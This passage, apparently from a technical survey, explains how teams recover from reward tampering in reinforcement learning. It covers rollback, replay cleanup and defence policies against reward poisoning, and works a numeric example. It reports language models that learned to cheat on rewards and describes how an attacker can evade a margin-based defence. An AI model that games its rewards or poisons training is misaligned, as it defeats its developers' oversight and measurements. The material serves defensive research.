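After finding tampering, a team can return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) from before the attack began. To choose one, the team needs a good estimate of when the attack began. Regular clean evaluations help because they show when performance started to fall. If the attack began at step 2 million, the team noticed at step 5 million, and the system keeps only the checkpoints from the last million steps, no clean copy is left.

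When the team restores the network's weights for an agent with a replay memory, it also has to remove any poisoned records from the memory, or the agent will start learning from them again at once. The team also has to restore or rebuild everything else that the false data changed, including value networks, world models and the running averages that a reward filter uses.

Training the damaged agent further with untampered rewards can work if it still explores enough to find the better action. An agent that chooses the wrong action 99.99% of the time tries the alternative about once in 10,000 steps, so starting again may well be faster.

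Training again from the beginning is safer but expensive, and it may not remove the problem if the starting model is contaminated. Gupta and Joshi describe six language models that first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Restarting reinforcement learning wouldn't have helped, because the models had learned the habit before it began. Selecting the examples by true reward instead of recorded reward removed the habit.

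The team must also fix the weakness before restarting the run. In one study, checking 16 sample answers per programming task predicted which tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted answers.

### Choosing actions when the rewards may be false

Sometimes a team suspects that its rewards have been tampered with but can't recover the true ones. Banihashem and colleagues show that an agent can still limit the damage if the attacker changes the rewards only as much as needed to make a chosen policy the best by a fixed margin. Such an attacker stops as soon as it reaches that margin, which leaves a recognisable pattern.

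Suppose action A truly pays 1.0 and action B pays 0.6, and the attacker wants B to lead by 0.1. The smallest change lowers A by 0.25 and raises B by 0.25, so the agent sees 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B. The lead is exactly 0.1, so the agent suspects an attack. Under this kind of attack, the true rewards must be

0.75 + x for A and 0.85 − x for B

for some unknown x of zero or more. If the agent always chooses B, its reward falls as x grows. If it chooses each action half the time, it earns 0.80 on average whatever x is, and no other choice guarantees as much. The agent therefore earns 0.80 instead of the 0.6 it would get from B, though less than the 1.0 it would get from A. If nobody had attacked and B's lead was a coincidence, the caution would cost only 0.05.

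With many states, the same reasoning gives an optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it does under the false ones. In a four-state example, the best policy scores 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03. Banihashem and colleagues give a condition under which the defence limits the damage, but they prove that when this condition doesn't hold, the defence policy can be worse than the attacker's in the worst case.

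An attacker can also evade this defence by making a larger change than necessary. If the agent assumes a margin of at most 0.2 and the attacker gives B a lead of 0.3, the agent does not flag the lead as suspicious and chooses B. An attacker who only wants to make the agent useless has little reason to keep the changes small, and one who keeps changing the rewards is not trying to impose a fixed policy.

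In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic study an attacker who adapts to the defence over many rounds. Their algorithm learns over those rounds how to set the defence's main parameter. Its total excess loss over the best fixed setting grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds about double it. They also prove that a weaker defence, which ignores the poisoned rewards and the structure of the attack, can keep losing at a constant rate against an attacker who learns how it behaves.

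Another approach is to train the learner against an attacker in advance. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) do this in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* with a transformer that learns a new task from the actions and rewards recorded in its input, without changing its weights. They train an attacker to falsify those rewards so that the transformer's true reward is as low as possible, while training the transformer to work out the best actions from the falsified record.
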